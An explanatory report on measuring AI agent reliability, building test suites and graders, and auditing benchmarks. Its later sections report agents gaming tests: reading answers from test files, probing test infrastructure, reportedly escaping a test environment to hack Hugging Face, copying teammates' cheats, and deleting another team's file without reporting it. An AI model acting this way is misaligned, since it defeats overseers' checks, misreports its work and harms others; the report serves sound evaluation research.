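The agents seemed to cope well when tools failed. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 kept at least 95% of their accuracy, and the other kept 62%. Changes to data formats also did little damage, and every agent kept at least 91% of its accuracy.

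The fault test was easier than a fault rate of 0.2 suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the harness retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the code ran as printed, only about 2% of calls ended in an error that reached the agent, and an agent making ten calls had an 81% chance of encountering none. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that agents can handle an unreliable service, though they do suggest that automatic retries in the harness help.

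Rewording the request reduced accuracy more. On GAIA, prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, and more than half of the agents lost at least 17% of their accuracy. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA had a prompt robustness of 0.77, so its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53%.

Most of the newest models' scores fell less on τ-bench, and GPT-5.5's did not fall at all. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a customer-service agent has few valid actions, which limits the damage from a misunderstanding. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a completely different web search, and each later step then builds on the wrong search.

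Some of the lost accuracy may come from the rewordings. GPT-4o was supposed to preserve the meaning, but the paper's examples show that it didn't always. In one, from a stronger set that the main results don't use, a passenger's "3 checked bags" became three bags in total, which could change the baggage fee. Another, in the style the main results do use, made the task easier. The original question asked for the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, and the reworded one asked about Paris.

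### Knowing when it is wrong

Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. On τ-bench, however, an agent's calibration can improve without any change in how it judges its work. An agent that always reports 90% confidence is badly overconfident if it succeeds on 20% of tasks, but almost calibrated if it succeeds on 80%. The table compares each real agent with an imaginary one that has the same accuracy and always reports 90% confidence.

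| Model on τ-bench | Accuracy | Actual calibration | Calibration if always 90% confident | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Higher accuracy alone could explain almost all of the improvement in calibration for these three models. This fits the paper's charts, which show all the agents severely overconfident on τ-bench, with only newer Claude models doing modestly better. Calibration on GAIA is more encouraging. GPT-5.5 scores 0.88, while an equally accurate agent that always reported 90% confidence would score 0.73.

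Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it showed no clear progress and got worse in some recent models. The most accurate agent on GAIA scores 0.57 for discrimination, only slightly better than guessing, while Claude 3 Haiku, which answers about one in eight questions correctly, scores 0.73. GPT-5.5 scores 0.76, so not every newer model has this problem.

Discrimination matters more than calibration to a company that wants to check only some of its agent's work. If the agent's confidence ratings separate good results from bad ones, the company can accept the half with the highest ratings and have people review the rest. It can choose a threshold from past results even if the percentages are wrong. If the ratings don't separate good results from bad ones, the company has to have people check everything or accept the average error rate.

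GAIA may be harder in this respect because the agent gets little feedback on whether its answer is right, whereas in τ-bench the simulated customer's replies can give the agent a clue.

### Fewer violations

Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its runs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. The rules concerned unauthorized changes, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks and customers who try to talk the agent out of a policy. Across the models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

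The remaining violations are not clearly milder. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but on τ-bench the average severity was 0.7 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.6 for GPT-5.5, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. GPT-5.5's average comes from only about five runs with violations, so it could easily be off. GPT-4o made all of these judgments, and a different judge might have found more or fewer violations.

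### Objections and replies

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. A developer can fix or avoid a known set of failures much more easily than failures that change from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but current agents are far from perfect, and researchers keep designing harder tests.

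Repeating the same task is informative for agents at today's accuracy on these tests. At an average of 80%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 17% to 80%. At 99%, the range is only 92% to 99%, so repeating the task adds much less. Repeats would still not show what happens when a customer phrases the request differently, or how much damage is done in the 1% of runs that fail.

A second objection is that consistency is not always good. A brainstorming agent that produces the same ideas every time is of little use, and a coding agent that can try several approaches may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid agent. The reply, which seems reasonable, is that users can drop or reweight any measure that doesn't suit their work. But the published overall scores still include consistency of actions. The refund agent loses points if it sometimes reads the policy before looking up the order and sometimes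 afterwards, although a customer wouldn't care.

The choice of weights can change the result considerably. GPT-5.5's overall score of 0.79 on GAIA is the average of 0.61 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability and 0.95 for robustness. For a company that mainly needs repeatable results, the consistency score is probably more relevant. A review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for reviews of unpublished papers, criticizes the equal weights because the paper gives little guidance on choosing others. In finance, for example, a rule violation may cost far more than an unpredictable computing bill. According to the review, some of the twelve measures may also overlap, and the average would then count the same quality twice.

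The reviewer also doubts the agents' confidence ratings, since the wording of a prompt can influence them. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-ratings because most users of commercial models cannot see the model's internal probabilities. Other methods need extra training data or a second model. Their results therefore describe what an ordinary user can learn by asking an agent how confident it is, and a better method might get more information from the agents about their likely failures.

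The narrow range of tests is harder to defend, since the study has only two sets of tasks, neither from medicine or law, and one harness for each. Rabanser and colleagues accept this limitation and plan to test Claude Code and Codex, which many programmers use. A different harness could change the scores a lot, especially for robustness, because the harness controls how often a failed tool call is retried.

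Several newer models also have no results. In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents. Princeton notes that the team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra are also missing. GPT-5.5 was about 19 points more accurate on τ-bench than a model released four months earlier, so the scores of the tested models may already be a poor guide to the agents companies are now choosing between.

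## What it takes to build and maintain a test suite for an agent

Public tests such as τ-bench compare models on someone else's tasks, so a company that wants to know whether its own refund agent works has to write its own tasks, decide what counts as success, and keep both up to date. Anthropic's January 2026 guide covers these steps in order. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught the subject to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, give another account in hamel.dev's *AI Evals* that differs from Anthropic's in places.

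### Collecting the tasks

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, so a small suite is enough to show them. The tasks can come from the checks developers already do by hand before a release, from the bug tracker and from customer complaints.

Husain and Shankar recommend reading more transcripts before writing the first test. Someone who knows the customers reads about 100 varied transcripts and notes in plain words whatever went wrong, without a prepared checklist. That person then groups the notes into types of failure and counts them. A language model can suggest similar cases only after the first 30 transcripts, because its guesses could bias the reader.

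A hundred transcripts will show the common failures but not all the rare ones. A failure that affects 3% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 100, but one that affects 0.5% has only a 39% chance. The shop can look for rare failures in complaints or unusually long transcripts, though a sample chosen that way can't show how common they are.

The two accounts disagree about whether to write tests before building a feature. Anthropic recommends writing tests for things the agent can't do yet and then improving the agent until it passes. Husain and Shankar say "generally no", because a language model can fail in too many ways to guess which will matter. They make an exception for specific rules where success is clear in advance. That exception covers much of what the refund shop needs to test. The shop knows before launch that it must never refund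 an undelivered parcel, but it will probably learn only from transcripts which explanations confuse customers.

### Writing tasks that graders can judge

According to Anthropic, a task is clear enough if two experts, working separately, would give the same verdict on the same run. "Refund the bottle if the customer has a good reason" is too vague, because experts will differ on what a good reason is. A rule that is clear enough is "Refund a delivered bottle to the original card once the customer has confirmed." Husain and Shankar prefer to have a single expert make the final decisions on quality, at least in smaller companies. The shop can do both by using a second expert to find unclear rules and letting the first decide how to fix them.

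Each task also needs a reference solution, a known good result that passes every grader. For a refund, this is the set of records that should exist at the end. The reference solution proves that the task is possible and that the graders accept a correct answer. Even well-known public tests contain faulty tasks. If a leading model fails a task every time over many runs, Anthropic first suspects a fault in the task, not the model.

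Some tasks should test whether the agent avoids unnecessary actions. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included questions the model should look up, such as the weather, and questions it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. If developers tested only the first kind, they could end up with an agent that searches for almost everything.

A test suite can also include too many tasks in which the agent should refuse a refund. If half of the shop's tasks should end without a refund and the grader checks only the records, an agent that never does anything scores 50%. Those tasks therefore need another check, such as whether the agent gave the customer the right reason.

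A small suite for the refund agent might look like this.

| Task | Correct outcome | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered bottle, customer confirms | One refund of $54.04 to the original card | Code |
| Parcel still in transit | No refund, and the agent explains why | Code for the records, a model for the explanation |
| Customer says no when asked to confirm | No refund | Code |
| Customer wants the money on a new card | No refund to that card, and an offer of the permitted methods | Code and a model |
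| Customer asks about somebody else's order | No refund, and no details revealed | Code and a model |
| Refund tool returns an error | No refund, and the agent admits it | Code and a model |
| Refund tool times out after the refund has gone through | Exactly one refund | Code |
| Customer only asks about the returns policy | No refund, and a correct answer | Code and a model |
| Customer wants a return and an exchange, but only one is possible | Whichever saves more, with both amounts stated | Code |

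The suite includes the timeout task because an agent that simply tries again would pay the customer twice. Each task would have three to five versions with different customers, orders and wordings, for a total of 27 to 45 tasks. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the records and uses the same harness as the live shop.

### Code, model and human graders

In the workshop *Ship Real Agents*, which uses a testing tool from Arize, Voss (2026) divides grading between code, models and people, much as Anthropic does.

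| Grader | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Wrong amounts, duplicate refunds, missing tool calls | Rudeness, misleading explanations, good answers in an unexpected form | Almost nothing to run, and a few passing and failing examples to check each rule |
| Language model | Poor explanations, the wrong tone, false claims of success | Errors it lacks the evidence to recognise | A model call for every check, and 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure |
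| Person | New kinds of failure, and errors that only an expert would notice | Errors in transcripts nobody reads, and some that tired reviewers overlook | Expert time for every transcript |

Anthropic advises grading with code wherever a rule can decide the result, as do Husain and Shankar. Model graders' verdicts vary from one attempt to the next. In *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), a study of teams at Microsoft, some developers called these graders "flaky" and had people review their verdicts.

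An example from Voss's workshop shows how misleading model graders can be. An agent wrote 13 financial reports, and a model grader that checked whether they were correct failed all 13. It had no access to current information and apparently rejected figures from 2026 because they were newer than its training data. Another model grader, which was given the agent's research and checked whether the same reports followed it, passed all 13. Neither score shows whether the reports were true, since the research could also have been wrong.

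A few lines of code then checked whether each report mentioned the right stock symbol, and failed two of the 13. In one of the failed runs, the agent had tried to save its report as a file instead of sending it to the user. The model grader that checked the reports against the research had passed that run.

### Calibrating a model grader against people

A model grader needs testing before anyone relies on it. Husain and Shankar recommend a separate grader for each type of failure, such as not passing a customer to a human when the policy requires it, with only two possible verdicts, pass and fail. An expert labels 100 to 200 transcripts, which the developer splits into three parts:

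- 10–20% can go into the grader's prompt as examples.
- 40–45% are for development. The developer compares the grader's verdicts with the expert's, reads the disagreements and revises the prompt.
- The remaining 40–45% are for one final test, because a prompt revised many times on the same transcripts may work only on those.

The final test measures the grader's catch rate (or true positive rate), which is the share of real failures it flags, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of good runs it flags by mistake. A grader that catches 8 of 10 failures and wrongly flags 5 of 100 good runs has a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

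That sounds accurate, but if failures are rare, most of its alarms will be false. Suppose that 20 of the shop's 1,000 conversations contain the failure. The grader flags 16 of those 20, and also 49 of the 980 good ones. Only about a quarter of the 65 flagged conversations have anything wrong with them, and the flagged share of 6.5% is more than three times the true failure rate. The shop can correct for this:

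true failure rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 2%, which is right.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimated false alarm rate, which comes from a small sample. If the final test included 40 good runs and the grader wrongly flagged two, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate is about 1% to 17%. If the actual rate were 7%, the shop would expect more than the 65 flags it got from good conversations alone, and its best estimate of the failure rate would be zero. To measure rare failures, the shop needs many more labelled good runs, or a person to read the 65 flagged conversations.

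### When to grade the path

*The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) draws on experience with coding agents at Google. Mullen and Gunderman rely more on checking an agent's steps than Anthropic, which prefers to grade the result. They argue that developers can't tell why an overall score has dropped, whereas a small test of one action shows exactly what changed. Their example test gives the agent a question about the weather in Mountain View and checks that it searches the web instead of answering from memory. But for complex tasks with several good routes, they also recommend checking the outcome.

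A sensible rule for the shop is to grade any step that would be wrong to skip even when the result is right, such as checking the customer's identity or getting their consent. Code can check that the customer sent a message between seeing the details and getting the refund, but a model or a person has to decide whether "yes, if it arrives by Friday" counts as consent.

### How many runs a suite needs

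Suppose the shop's agent passes 45 of 50 tasks. Its score is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the agent could fail anywhere from about one customer in 25 to one in five.

If an agent has no failures in n runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. An agent that passes all 50 tasks in a suite could therefore still fail up to about 6% of the time, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

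Comparing two versions takes more runs. If p₁ and p₂ are their success rates, then

runs per version ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the usual choices of a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 90% and 95%, the formula gives 432 runs. The table uses a slightly more careful version, which gives 435.

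| Success rates to tell apart | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 39 |
| 80% and 90% | 199 |
| 90% and 95% | 435 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,319 |

This supports Anthropic's advice to start small. About 40 tasks are enough to detect an agent's improvement from a 50% to an 80% success rate. Once the agent succeeds 90% of the time, that many tasks will usually not be enough to detect a change that halves its failures.

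The shop can save some runs by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. If the new version fixes 7% of tasks and breaks 2%, about 280 tasks are enough, with each version run once per task.

Repeating a small suite is less of a saving than it looks, because the 435 runs have to be independent. Running 50 tasks nine times gives 450 runs, but an agent tends to get the same result each time it tries a task. Statisticians measure this similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. If it is 0.5, the 450 runs are worth only

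450 / (1 + (9 − 1) × 0.5) = 90 independent runs

The repeats give a precise picture of those 50 tasks, but they reveal little about how the agent would do on a 51st.

### Why no suite covers everything

The refund conversation can branch at six or more points: whether the customer's identity checks out, where the parcel is, which payment method the customer wants, whether the customer agrees, what the refund tool returns, and what the customer asks for next. If each of these six has three possible outcomes, there are 3^6, or 729, paths.

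Wording each of the 729 paths in three ways gives 2,187 tests. Repeating each test with no tool failing, and then with each of the four tools failing in turn, raises the total to 10,935. Running each of these five times takes 54,675 runs for one fairly simple job.

Testers of ordinary software have the same problem and often settle for covering every pair of conditions. If six conditions have three possibilities each, 12 well-chosen tests can include every pair, such as an undelivered parcel together with a request for a new card. These tests can still miss a failure that needs three particular conditions at once. The shop also can't fully control which path a run takes, because the agent chooses some of the steps.

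Developers can test the harness much more thoroughly than the whole agent, because they can feed it preset model outputs and get the same behaviour every time. Many don't test it thoroughly, though. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the code that depends on model output in ten widely used open-source agents. On average, the existing tests ran only 44% of the lines in that code, ranging from 5% for RD-Agent to 93% for Kimi Code. When the researchers planted artificial bugs there, the tests caught 34% of them.

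Xiong and colleagues then built a tool that writes tests for this kind of code. It found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. In a larger review, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source projects and found that tests of failures across several tool calls are rare.

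### Keeping the suite useful

Developers still have to read transcripts after the suite is running, since a score doesn't show whether the agent or the grader was wrong. In Voss's workshop, the transcripts showed why the reports were missing. The agent had done its research properly, but the prompt contained the instruction "write a report" without specifying where, so the agent tried to create a file. Husain and Shankar suggest reading 10 to 20 transcripts a week, and at least 100 new ones in a fuller review every two to four weeks. In a long transcript, they look for the first error, because it often causes later ones.

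A task that the agent passes nearly every time no longer helps developers improve the agent. Anthropic moves such tasks into a separate regression suite, which the agent should pass almost 100% of the time. Husain and Shankar are quicker to drop these tasks, especially those that need an expensive model grader. They would run a cheap code check after every change, but if an expensive check always passes, they would keep it only if a failure would be serious, such as revealing a client's confidential information.

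Even if each test passes "almost 100%" of the time, a large suite will often have at least one failure. An agent that passes each of 50 regression tests 99% of the time passes all 50 only about 60% of the time, so a rule that blocks any change after a single failure would block about 40% of harmless changes. Mullen and Gunderman recommend running tests in batches and tracking the pass rates instead. For example, the shop could run each test five times, for a total of 250 runs, and investigate any test that fails at least twice. This would flag about 5% of harmless changes, and it would catch a test whose pass rate had dropped to 50% about 81% of the time.

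Developers also need to hold back some tasks while they improve the agent, or they may improve only its score on the tasks they use. In *AutoRAGBench*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. One agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, kept testing its system on the same questions. Three hours into one build, the system scored 53 on 100 questions used repeatedly for testing and 35 on 100 new ones. Over all its builds, Luna had the largest typical gain on its own practice questions, but its finished systems scored lowest of the nine agents' on the hidden test. The 18-point gap in that build was unusually large. The median gap across the builds that could be compared was 2.3 points, and part of that may be because the practice questions were easier.

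### What testing costs

The largest published bills come from research groups that test many models. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine sets of tasks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Their software cut the time from weeks to hours by spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on a selection of that leaderboard's tests at roughly $800 in fees to model providers. Running the whole selection five times to measure the agent's consistency would cost about $4,000.

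These prices limit what researchers can compare. By the time of *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), the leaderboard had data on 54 models, but only nine had results on every test.

At $1.84 per run, the shop would pay about $1,600 to distinguish an agent that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 95% of the time, and about $100,000 to run all 54,675 tests of the refund conversation. A refund test probably costs less to run than most of the leaderboard's tasks, so the real figures would be lower.

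For a small company, people's time may well cost more than the runs. Husain and Shankar allow half an hour to review 20 to 50 outputs. At that speed, reading the transcripts of both versions would take 9 to 22 hours, and labelling examples for five model graders would take 5 to 25 hours. Long agent transcripts would take longer to review.

METR's experience also suggests that computing takes up only a small part of the time needed to test a model. Its roughly 1,000 runs for a new model should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the software that runs the tasks breaks down, some tasks need repairs, and several people review runs in which the model may have cheated. METR has too few staff to test every release, and its list of recent models without a time horizon includes Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

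According to Anthropic, the team behind Bolt, an agent that builds apps, took three months to build its test suite and started only when the agent was already widely used. The suite combines code checks, model graders and other agents that try out the finished apps in a browser. Anthropic doesn't report how many people worked on it, so the total effort is unknown.

A team has to repeat some of this work whenever the underlying model changes. It has to rerun its suite, adjust its prompts and read a new batch of transcripts, because the new model may fail in new ways. If its graders use the same model, it also has to recalibrate them. Anthropic claims that teams with a test suite can upgrade in days, while teams without one face weeks of testing. In the announcement for its *Evals for AI Agents* (2026), it also says that most teams can't tell whether a new model improves their product. Anthropic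 gives no data for either claim, and it benefits when customers adopt its new models quickly.

A team that already has a test suite may still be unable to judge a new model quickly. The code-review company Qodo was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first, because Qodo's tests consisted of short coding tasks and the model had improved mostly on longer ones. Qodo had to build a new set of tests to see the improvement.

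### The claim that evaluation takes most of the effort

Husain and Shankar report spending 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects (*How much of my development budget should I allocate to evals?*, hamel.dev, 2025). They expect most of that effort to go into understanding failures rather than building automated checks.

The 60–80% figure is testimony from experienced practitioners, not a measurement. They don't say how many projects it covers or how they recorded the time. They also sell a course on evaluation, and the projects they work on probably have more trouble with evaluation than most. They treat evaluation as part of development, much like debugging, so the figure includes a lot of work that other programmers would call fixing bugs.

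In the Microsoft study *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, 76.6% of survey respondents said they put manual effort into evaluation. The figure doesn't measure how much effort they put in, which could be an hour a month. *Results-Actionability Gap*, an interview study by van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), incorrectly cites the study as showing that teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing.

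The closest thing to a measurement of this effort concerns AI developers, not human ones. Zhang and colleagues recorded how four OpenAI models spent their time while building 36 question-answering systems. Testing and analysis accounted for 57–87% of the time, depending on the model, and 55–70% of the text the models produced. Three of the four spent less than 10% of their time writing code.

Some of that time was spent waiting for tests to finish. GPT-5.6 Luna waited an average of 3.27 hours per build, out of a limit of six. But GPT-6.1 Sol waited only 0.27 hours and still spent more than half of its time on testing and analysis. A more serious problem is that the researchers told any agent that finished early to keep working, so spare time could easily go into more testing. The agents also had a single score to improve, while a human team has many other things to do, such as talking to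 customers.

*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a ten-day project that used agents to write exam questions. Of about 80 hours of human time, 15% went on designing the evaluation and analysing the results, and 52.5% on building and running the system. The 52.5% includes testing scripts, so the total share for testing lies somewhere between 15% and 67.5%. These figures are approximate and come from one project.

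Some developers argue that a new agent needs little formal testing. Mullen and Gunderman see no point in running a test suite until a coding agent is good enough to help write its own code. Until then, they advise developers to use the agent themselves and follow their instincts. Anthropic, which argues for starting tests early, concedes that teams can get "surprisingly far" with manual testing and intuition. It began developing its coding agent, Claude Code, that way and added a test suite later.

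Many teams seem to rely on human judgment to test their agents. Of the 19 practitioners van der Maden and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 12 started with informal "vibe checks" and only three used model graders. Van der Maden and colleagues consider these checks a reasonable response to unpredictable models. The checks can also be quite systematic. One designer of a creative-writing assistant kept a huge spreadsheet of prompts and characters and marked each result on whether it sounded like a real person. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of the deployed agents depended mainly on human evaluation.

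But these teams do evaluate their agents, by hand. If a developer spends most of the week trying out the agent and reading what it did, that time would count towards Husain and Shankar's 60–80%, even without any automated tests. The opposing case is therefore a good argument against building a large test suite too early, but doesn't show that evaluation takes little time. Checking by hand also gets harder as the agent gains users. Anthropic says the breaking point often comes when users complain that the agent feels worse after a change, and the team can only guess whether they're right.

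## Audits of agent tests and expert review of the work

An agent may fail a test because the task or the grader was faulty, and it may pass by cheating or by doing work that passes the grader but wouldn't satisfy a customer. Auditors look for these problems by reviewing the tasks, graders and transcripts. Another check is to ask someone who does that kind of work whether the result is good enough to use.

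### Faults that lower the score

Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research by running the original code. According to Anthropic, one of its researchers found several faults in the test. For example, the grader marked 96.12 wrong because it expected 96.124991..., and some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. With the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Some of that 53-point gain probably came from the change of harness.

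Some of METR's tasks penalised agents for following the instructions, which were to reach a stated score, because the grader passed only results that beat it. Claude models that stopped at the target did worse than models that ignored it and kept going. An audit of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, found that a task could require a script without specifying where to save it, while the grader checked only one location.

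Faulty tasks also hide differences between agents. Rabanser and colleagues removed 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench as faulty. On the remaining 26, GPT-5.2 scored 60.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 79.5%, a lead of 19 points. If both models had failed all 24 faulty tasks, they would have scored 31% and 41% on the full set, a lead of 10 points.

Audits like these often start with a disappointing score, such as the 42% that Anthropic's model got. Developers have much less reason to investigate a score that looks too good, so the corrections they publish may make tests seem harsher than they are overall.

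### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from past changes to real software projects. The agent receives a description of a feature and has to write code that passes hidden tests without breaking anything else. OpenAI recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, an older test that OpenAI no longer considered meaningful. The top model score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

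OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its 2026 audit of the replacement. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents built on Codex examined each flagged task several times, running the tests and reading the surrounding code. A researcher then made the final decision, and 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the full set, were judged broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the test.

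The faults fell into four main types. The refund suite could have any of them.

| Fault | What it would look like in the refund suite | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are too strict | The grader accepts only the exact words "Your refund has been issued" | Too low |
| The task leaves out a requirement | The grader wants a note in the customer's file, which nobody asked for | Too low |
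| The task is misleading | The task says to refund a gift card, but the grader expects the original card | Too low |
| The tests check too little | The grader checks that a refund exists but not how much it was for | Too high |

If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that scores 80.3% may have passed anywhere from 72% to 100% of the sound ones. It must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, because the sound ones make up only 70% of the test. Broken tasks are easy to pass when their tests check too little. In other cases, the model may have guessed a requirement missing from the task or remembered the original code from its training data.

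The true share of broken tasks could be higher than 34.1%, because the engineers reviewed only the tasks the filter had flagged. The filter used records of failed attempts, so it was probably better at finding tasks that agents failed unfairly than tasks they passed unfairly. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that check too little, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

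Other tests have similar problems. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI began publishing audits of other people's tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a new batch of eight tests, Epoch verified one, judged three flawed, and could not judge the other four because they provided too little information.

### Answers the agent wasn't meant to have

NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in the real situation the test imitates. For example, Rabanser and colleagues caught agents visiting websites that contained GAIA's answers.

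Cheating of this kind can inflate scores a lot. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks that required breaking into a system and retrieving hidden text. Each model tried each task once under each of three prompts, and Kouremetis audited all 1,518 transcripts. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Their cheating included searching the web for published solutions and reading the hidden text from the test's own files.

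Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Some of the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more when a prompt told them not to, but each had only 23 runs per prompt, so the increase may be chance.

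These rates are much higher than in earlier audits. NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of transcripts from Cybench, an established cybersecurity test. Kouremetis reports that 37.1% of passes involved cheating, which is about 15% of all runs. The 15% rate is about 50 times NIST's, but the two audits may have covered different models with different access to the internet, which would matter a great deal when the answers are online.

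Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. It counted any action that broke an explicit rule or went outside the scope of the task. It used a language model to search the transcripts for these actions, and because that model may miss some cases, AISI treats its figures as minimums. The Decoder reported the result under the title *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway.

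In July 2026, some OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Agents can also learn to cheat from other agents' work. Anthropic's Claude gained an advantage from version histories left by earlier runs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when such records contain a cheat, using 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected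 the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

The effect carried over to new tasks. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no shared record, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The instructions may explain some of the cheating, because an agent could read them as permission to do whatever passes the tests. But both groups had the same instructions, so the wording can't explain the difference. A developer who lets agents read each other's transcripts should therefore delete the cheats, because marking them as rejected isn't enough.

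Exploiting a loophole is not always clearly cheating. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, credits GPT-6 Astra with a "creative way" to break Epoch's board game test, much like the loophole Opus 4.5 found in the airline's policy. Either way, the score no longer measures what the test was built to measure.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks so that code can reliably detect when an agent takes one, without relying on people or model graders to spot the cheating in a long transcript. It can't detect shortcuts that nobody planted, so the amount of cheating it finds is another minimum.

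### From 0.8% to 62.8%

The startup Gray Swan measures cheating in more ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a cheating test that covers 20 models. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

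| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model would score 4% if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the others, or if it cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario. A company could avoid the first model's cheating by not using it for that kind of job, but the second model could cheat on any job.

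The small differences at the top of the table don't mean much. Five runs of 25 scenarios would make 125 runs, so 0.8% would be a single run. Some scenarios probably have several variants, because 4.1% isn't a whole number of runs out of 125, but the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 may still be only a handful of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash differs from both by far more than that. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so which company made a model isn't a reliable guide to how often it cheats.

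*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that such shortcuts are a warning about higher-stakes work. There is some evidence for this. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But nobody has shown that an agent that cheats in 4% of Gray Swan's runs will cheat in 4% of a company's jobs, and Gray Swan presumably chose its scenarios because they offer a tempting shortcut.

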